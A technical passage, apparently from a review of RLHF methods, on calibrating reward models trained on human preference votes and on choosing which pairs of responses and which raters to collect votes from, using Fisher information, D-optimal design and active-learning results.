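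In simulations with fast and slow raters, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on real votes from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four judgments per pair, and repeated each experiment with 30 random splits of the data. Response time did not help on these votes. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice itself.

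Two other signals did better. Ranking pairs by how much the four workers agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley–Terry's final accuracy. Ranking pairs by whether the workers called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

The good results from using agreement support collecting several votes per pair, but not necessarily ranking pairs by agreement. Soft labels could use the same information by setting the training target to 75% when three of the four workers agree, but the main comparison does not include them. Some of the benefit on MultiPref's own test votes came from the form of the loss, since even random strength rankings beat Bradley–Terry training of the same length. That benefit did not carry over to RewardBench 2.

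A reward model can learn the relative strengths of preferences without being calibrated. If the true score gaps for two pairs are 1 and 3 and a model predicts 2 and 6, it has learned the relative strengths perfectly, but it gives the higher-scoring response in the first pair an 88% chance of winning instead of 73%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose measuring strength separately, by the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. Analysts can calculate this correlation exactly only in simulations, where they know the true gaps.

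### Rescaling after training

The simplest way to improve calibration is to keep the reward model fixed and multiply all its score gaps by one number c, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out votes. The prediction becomes σ(c(r_1 − r_2)). A positive c doesn't change the ranking or the accuracy.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) shows that a single scaling factor can remove most of an AI judge's calibration error. Eight AI judges graded pairs of Chatbot Arena responses on six criteria, and the average difference in grades was each judge's score gap. For Qwen3-32B, the best calibrated judge, putting the raw gap into the logistic curve gave a calibration error of 0.14 against human votes. Multiplying the gap by 0.50 reduced the error to 0.03 and lowered the predicted chance of winning with a two-point lead from 88% to 73%.

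They also used the rescaled probabilities as soft labels when estimating Elo ratings for 55 models. For each model, they fitted c only on human votes between the other models. With hard labels, which record only the judges' wins and losses, the ratings differed from human-based ones by 45.9 Elo points on average. Soft labels reduced the difference to 17.9 and hardly changed the order of the models. The hard labels had exaggerated the rating gaps between strong and weak models, because a judge that detects a small difference every time gives one model nearly all the wins. These results concern leaderboards, but the same exaggeration could affect a reward model trained on AI votes.

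Whether one multiplier is enough depends on the type of noise. Normally distributed noise in the quality gaps, as in an alternative model that *RewardUQ* describes, shrinks the apparent gaps much as response deviations do, so a smaller multiplier corrects most of the error. Random voters instead impose a ceiling. In the pooling example, plain Bradley–Terry already uses the best single multiplier, so rescaling its scores cannot help. Adding an error floor e solves the problem:

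P(1 beats 2) = e + (1 − 2e) σ(c(r_1 − r_2)).

With e = 0.25 and c = 4.8, this formula turns the plain model's scores into the correct 69% and 75%. It needs two numbers and no information about who voted.

Kargi and Salinas's data hint at such a ceiling. When a judge's score gap exceeded 4, people agreed with the judge 85% of the time, averaged over the eight judges. With the average multiplier of 0.48, predicted agreement is 87% at a gap of exactly 4 and higher at larger gaps. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the figures are averages over quite different judges.

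No choice of c and e can correct an error in the ranking. If the reward model puts the wrong response ahead because it favours one generator's style, or because most raters share a mistake, that response stays ahead after rescaling. Rescaling also applies the same correction to every prompt. If raters are more careful with code than with poems, the rescaled predictions can be right on average but wrong for both topics. A developer with enough withheld votes on each topic could fit separate values of c and e for a few broad topics.

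### Testing the whole procedure

None of the studies discussed here fits generator, prompt and rater terms together, trains a reward model on the adjusted votes and tests its calibration on held-out human votes. RPO trains on adjusted votes but has no real rater identities and does not measure calibration. *RewardUQ* and Thies and colleagues measure calibration, but on benchmark answers and without adjusting the votes. ResponseRank uses rater identities only to group votes before ranking them by strength. Among the models from earlier sections, DualEval reports calibration against a reward model's preferences, am-ELO predicts votes slightly better but does not train a reward model, and the variance-aware reward models had mixed results on human preferences.

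The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Discounting suspicious votes can produce better language models, and agreement between raters contains useful information about strength, but neither result shows that the predicted probabilities improve. Direct evidence of better calibration against human votes comes from Kargi and Salinas's rescaling, which has no rater or prompt terms.

A fair test would compare the joint model with a plain reward model after rescaling, with and without an error floor. All the models should train on the same votes, set their scale on the same withheld portion, and be tested on a third portion. The joint model should make two sets of predictions on the test votes, one using each rater's own reliability and one averaging over all raters. The first shows whether the rater terms contain real information. The second should be compared with the plain model's predictions,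 since the plain model doesn't use rater identities.

The test need not be very large. In the pooling example, about 800 independent votes would be enough to detect, at two standard errors, the difference in log loss between plain Bradley–Terry and the correct average over raters. Real differences may be smaller, and votes on the same prompt are not independent, so several thousand votes spread over many prompts would be safer. Most of the cost would come from the training votes, because each rater must judge enough pairs to make their individual reliability worth estimating.

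## Choosing the comparisons that carry the most information

Most of the cost comes from the training votes, so a developer wants each one to improve the model as much as possible. A vote barely helps if its outcome is almost certain in advance or if the rater is close to guessing. A joint model represents these two cases separately, so a developer can use it to choose both the pair of responses and the rater.

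### Information about quality and about raters

Fisher information measures how much an observation should sharpen the estimate of a parameter, on average. Suppose that the first of two responses leads by a quality gap Δ on a prompt with discrimination a = 1. A rater with reliability β chooses it with probability p = σ(βΔ). Let y be 1 if the rater chooses it and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the vote is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to Δ is β(y − p). Fisher information is the average square of this derivative. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p),

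information about Δ = β² p(1 − p).

One vote from a reliable rater (β = 1) provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about the quality gap when the responses are tied and 0.105 when the gap is 2. The information from independent votes adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires 100 votes on a tied pair and about 240 on a pair with a gap of 2. A vote from a rater with β = 0.5 provides only 0.063 units on a tied pair, so the same precision requires 400 votes.

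Many selection methods use uncertainty sampling, which chooses the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, and ignores the factor β². A predicted 50% may mean that the responses are close or that the rater is guessing. If one response leads by 2, a reliable rater would choose it 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.1 would choose it 55% of the time. Uncertainty sampling would send the pair to the second rater, whose vote contains about one-fortieth as much information about the gap.

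The derivative with respect to β is Δ(y − p), which gives

information about β = Δ² p(1 − p).

The table shows both quantities for a rater with β = 1.

| Quality gap Δ | Better response wins | Information about Δ | Information about β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |

Close pairs are best for learning about generator quality, while clear pairs are best for learning about raters. Votes on a tied pair give no information about reliability, because good and bad raters both split evenly on it. If the quality gaps are known, estimating a rater's reliability β with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 9 votes at a gap of 2.4 and about 20 at a gap of 1. This supports the common practice of screening new raters with fairly obvious pairs.

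The best quality gap for testing a rater depends on how the rater is unreliable. In Crowd-BT, where a rater reverses some votes at random, pairs with a wider gap always give more information about the share of votes left unreversed. If that share is 80%, the information is 0.9 at a gap of 1 and 6.0 at a gap of 5. The clearest pairs are therefore the best test for raters who click without reading.

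When the gap Δ and the reliability β are both unknown, a vote gives information only about their product, βΔ, so the developer still needs overlapping votes to separate them.

### From quality gaps to reward features

A reward model has to learn how quality depends on the text. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. In a neural reward model, these features can be the outputs of the last layer before the score. Let z be the vector of differences between the two responses' features. Each vote contributes the matrix β² p(1 − p) zzᵀ, and these matrices sum to the information matrix M. The inverse of M approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

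D-optimal design, a method from the classical statistics of experiments, chooses votes to make the determinant of M as large as possible. A large determinant means that the plausible values of the weights occupy a small volume. Adding one vote multiplies the determinant by

1 + β² p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z.

The last factor, zᵀM⁻¹z, is the current variance of the estimated quality gap. D-optimal design therefore favours pairs whose gap is still uncertain, but gives them lower priority if the outcome is predictable or the rater is unreliable.

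Suppose there are two features, accuracy and clarity, and the votes so far have given M the entries 10 for accuracy, 1 for clarity and 0 elsewhere. The responses in pair A differ by one unit in accuracy, and the model gives one of them a 50% chance of being preferred. The responses in pair B differ by one unit in clarity, and the model gives one of them an 88% chance. With a reliable rater, a vote on A raises the determinant from 10 to 10.25, while a vote on B raises it to 11.05. B is the better choice because the earlier votes provided little information about clarity, whereas uncertainty sampling would choose A because its outcome is harder to predict.

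Near-copies are an extreme case. Uncertainty sampling favours pairs of almost identical responses because each response has a predicted 50% chance of winning, but z is close to zero, so the vote provides almost no information for training the reward model.

### Active reward modelling

In active learning, a developer repeatedly selects a batch of pairs, collects votes on them and retrains the model. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses, using existing reward models to supply the votes. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. They then retrained a small network that scored responses from their embeddings, and measured how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt.

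They repeated the experiment with three open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of D-optimal design did best, and their results varied less between runs than those of the other methods. One of the methods they beat maximises the same determinant without the factor p(1 − p), so it helps to consider how predictable each vote is as well as how much the responses differ. The researchers show the advantage in learning curves and do not give a percentage of labels saved.

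D-optimal design worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, possibly because of how the researchers built each batch. There were too many possible batches to compare, so they scored each pair separately and took the highest-scoring ones, which can put several similar pairs in one batch. Comparing responses to different prompts usually improved efficiency, most noticeably for uncertainty sampling, perhaps because the two responses are less likely to be nearly identical.

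Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design can waste votes on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose that the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the whole interval from 1 to 5 is above zero, so the better response is known. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be better. Their greedy method chooses the pair with the largest value of

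width of the interval on each side − size of the estimated gap.

The difference is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the method selects the second pair for a vote.

In theory the savings can be large. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs, each depending on a separate feature, where one pair has a small gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. A related method that always reduces the largest uncertainty spreads its votes almost evenly and needs a number roughly proportional to d/ε². The greedy method needs roughly d + 1/ε², because it stops asking about the clear pairs. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200. (They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their rough ratio is meaningful.)

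Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on human votes from the same Anthropic data, training only a linear output layer on embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy method predicted withheld votes more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved more slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy method.

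They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy method beat every alternative on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage over D-optimal design was one of the smaller ones.

Their method suits a developer who only needs to know which response is better. Further votes on a pair add little under this method once the winner is clear, even if the estimated gap could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Gaps of 1 and 5 correspond to win probabilities of 73% and 99%, so a calibrated reward model would need a more precise estimate.

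### When random selection does as well

Random selection is hard to beat when the pool of pairs is already varied. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared pairs whose two responses had dissimilar embeddings with random samples of the same size. Selecting pairs this way made little difference for reward models with at least 1 billion parameters, but often improved a model with 350 million. The selection rule ignores what the model has already learned and how predictable the vote is, so the result does not show that D-optimal design would help as little.

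A poor selection rule can also do worse than random selection. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, 60 pairs had large gaps and differed in many directions, while 40 had small gaps and all differed along the same direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its votes on the 40 close pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. It confidently identified the winner in far fewer pairs than the other methods did, including random selection.

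Neither active-learning experiment on the Anthropic data collected new votes from people. Shen, Sun and Ton used reward models as raters, and Zhao and Jun revealed existing human labels. Selected pairs may be harder for people than random ones, so they could take longer to judge and produce more careless votes. If a close pair takes three times as long to judge as a pair with a gap of 2, the clearer pair provides more information per minute, because its information per vote (0.105) is more than a third of the close pair's (0.25).

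### Choosing the rater as well

A developer can choose each pair and rater together, instead of selecting pairs first and then assigning them to whoever is available. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply D-optimal design to these combinations of pair and rater. They call the raters teachers and let each one's reliability vary by topic. Their method selects the available combinations for which a vote would each increase the determinant by the largest factors.

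Earlier methods of teacher selection assume that a rater is equally reliable on all topics. Suppose rater A has β = 1.5 on maths and 0.5 on poetry, while rater B has 0.5 on maths and 1 on poetry. A has the higher average, so a method that ignores topics would send both kinds of pair to A. On one tied pair of each kind, A's votes supply 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 units of information. Sending the poetry pair to B instead raises the total to 0.81, a 30% increase from the same number of votes.

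A more reliable rater supplies more information about close pairs but can supply less when one response is much better than the other. On a tied pair, a rater with β = 2 supplies four times as much information as one with β = 1. When the gap is 3, the rater with β = 2 chooses the better response 99.8% of the time and supplies 0.010 units of information, compared with 0.045 from the rater with β = 1, whose occasional errors help to show how large the gap is. A developer should therefore reserve the most reliable raters for close pairs on the topics they judge best.

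Liu and colleagues prove that, as votes accumulate, their method makes the reward estimates as precise as possible by the D-optimal measure. They also bound the loss in reward from using the resulting policy instead of the best one, and this bound shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of votes. They report that, in simulations and experiments with language models, their method estimates rewards better than selecting only conversations, only teachers or at random, and gives better results when the reward model picks the best of several responses.

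Their theory treats each rater's reliability as known. When it is unknown, they suggest estimating it from earlier votes, as they did with PRISM, which records who cast each vote. These estimates are noisy, and choosing the rater with the highest one tends to select an overestimate. If 20 raters all have a true β of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the highest estimate will be about 1.9 on average. The method would then overestimate the information in that rater's vote on a tied pair by a factor of 3.7. Pulling the estimates towards the raters' average reduces this error.

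A method that estimates raters' reliability from their agreement with the consensus may also stop assigning comparisons to experts who disagree with a mistaken majority, and so collect fewer of the votes that could correct the mistake.

### DualEval's smaller set of questions

A developer evaluating generators can use the same calculations to choose prompts. In DualEval, Li and colleagues scored each benchmark question by a²p(1 − p), averaged over the 18 generators, where p is a generator's estimated chance of answering correctly. For open-ended prompts, they measured how sensitive each predicted preference was to the two generators' qualities and averaged this over the pairs.

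They then kept only the highest-scoring questions and prompts and re-estimated each generator's quality. In coding, maths and specialist knowledge, rankings from the top 10% correlated at 0.95 or more with the full ranking, and rankings from the top 30% at 0.99 or more. In coding, the top 10% is 60 of the 600 items.

Choosing items by discrimination alone did nearly as well, but choosing those with difficulties closest to the median generator's quality was less reliable. This makes sense because the information formula squares discrimination (a). At even odds, an item with a = 2 gives 16 times as much information as one with a = 0.5. When a = 1, moving an item's difficulty from a generator's quality to 2 units away reduces the information only from 0.25 to 0.105.

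The savings look larger than they would be in practice, because Li and colleagues estimated every item's difficulty and discrimination from the full data and kept those values fixed. They could identify the best 60 coding items only after all 18 generators had answered all 600, and they then tested whether those 60 reproduced the full ranking from the same results. A stricter test would select the items using some of the generators and then rank the others.

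The best items can also lose their value when new generators arrive. "Stone XOR", a coding question with a discrimination of 72.7, gives about 1,300 units of information about a generator whose quality equals the question's difficulty. This falls to 3.7 if quality and difficulty differ by 0.1, and to 0.003 if they differ by 0.2. A question with a discrimination of 1 gives about 0.25 at all these distances. Li and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating the selected set as the generators change.

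### Wrong early estimates

Every formula that contains p(1 − p) depends on an estimate of the quantity the votes are meant to reveal. If a few lucky wins make an evenly matched pair look like it has a gap of 4, the estimated information per vote drops from 0.25 to 0.018, and the method may not return to the pair to correct the mistake. In a neural reward model, the features also change during training, so pairs that looked informative in one round may not in the next. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how well the usual approximations work for deep reward models.

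Adding some random comparisons is a simple safeguard against leaving pairs uncompared. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated judges ranking pieces of work, as in educational assessment. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, uncertainty sampling compared only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing a pair at random 20% of the time raised this to 72% and left the final ranking about as accurate. They prove that the estimated scores converge to the true ones if every pair keeps receiving a minimum share of the comparisons and the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. Purely greedy selection does not meet the first condition, although it worked well in these simulations.

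The best method also depended on how noisy the votes were. Uncertainty sampling produced the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a method that tries to spread out the items' estimated scores did better. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that uncertainty sampling keeps returning to pairs that look uncertain only because the votes are noisy. Even at that level, uncertainty sampling gave better estimates of how uncertain each item's rank was. All the judges were equally noisy in these simulations, so they do not test whether the methods confuse close pairs with poor raters.

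### Selected votes and calibration

Actively selected votes are not a random sample of the comparisons that a reward model will face. This does little harm with enough data if the model of the votes is correct, because the fit accounts for the difference in quality within each pair. If that model is wrong, the selection affects which errors it makes.

In the earlier example, where half the raters had β = 2 and half voted at random, plain Bradley–Terry fitted to votes at gaps of 1 and 3 predicted a 78% win rate at a gap of 3, close to the true 75%. If a selection method collects votes only on nearly tied pairs, the same model predicts 95% at a gap of 3. Those votes show how quickly the win rate rises near even odds, but not the ceiling that the random voters impose.

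Shen, Sharma and Qin's experiments also show that the mix of training votes can change calibration with little effect on accuracy. When they reversed 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the reward models kept at least 93% of their best accuracy. In one example, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The reversed labels pulled the predictions towards 50%, which presumably corrected some overconfidence. A selection method that changes the share of contradictory votes could make calibration better or worse.

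Active selection can also distort measures of reliability. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning from educational research that adaptive pairing artificially inflates the usual reliability scores. The version of Zhao and Jun's method that has a formal guarantee chooses pairs adaptively, then collects new votes on all of them and fits the final model only to those new votes. It does this because the confidence intervals require pairs chosen without reference to the votes used in the fit. This takes many extra votes. An alternative that needs fewer is to set aside a random sample of pairs and raters and use those votes only to rescale and test the predictions.

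### Votes for rankings and votes for rewards

A comparison that is very informative for a leaderboard can be useless for a reward model, and vice versa. For example, if both responses come from the same generator, the vote provides no information about how generators rank, but it can still provide the full 0.25 of information about the quality gap between the two responses.

A leaderboard benefits most from votes on new prompts, while repeated votes on the same pair of responses help to separate response quality from rater reliability. Suppose that two generators have the same average quality, and that the difference between their responses' deviations from those averages has variance 4. A hundred votes on one pair of responses may measure the gap between those responses with a standard error of about 0.2. But that gap typically differs from the gap between the generators' averages by about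 2, and more votes on the same pair won't reduce that difference. A hundred single votes on different prompts would estimate the gap between the averages with a standard error of about 0.32.

Choosing prompts by discrimination creates a similar conflict. If coding questions discriminate well and poems do not, a method that maximises information about a single overall ranking will select mostly coding prompts. The ranking may be precise, but a reward model trained on the same votes would learn little about what makes a poem good. A developer who wants to use one set of votes for both purposes can set a minimum number of comparisons for each topic and for pairs from the same generator, then select the most informative comparisons within those limits.
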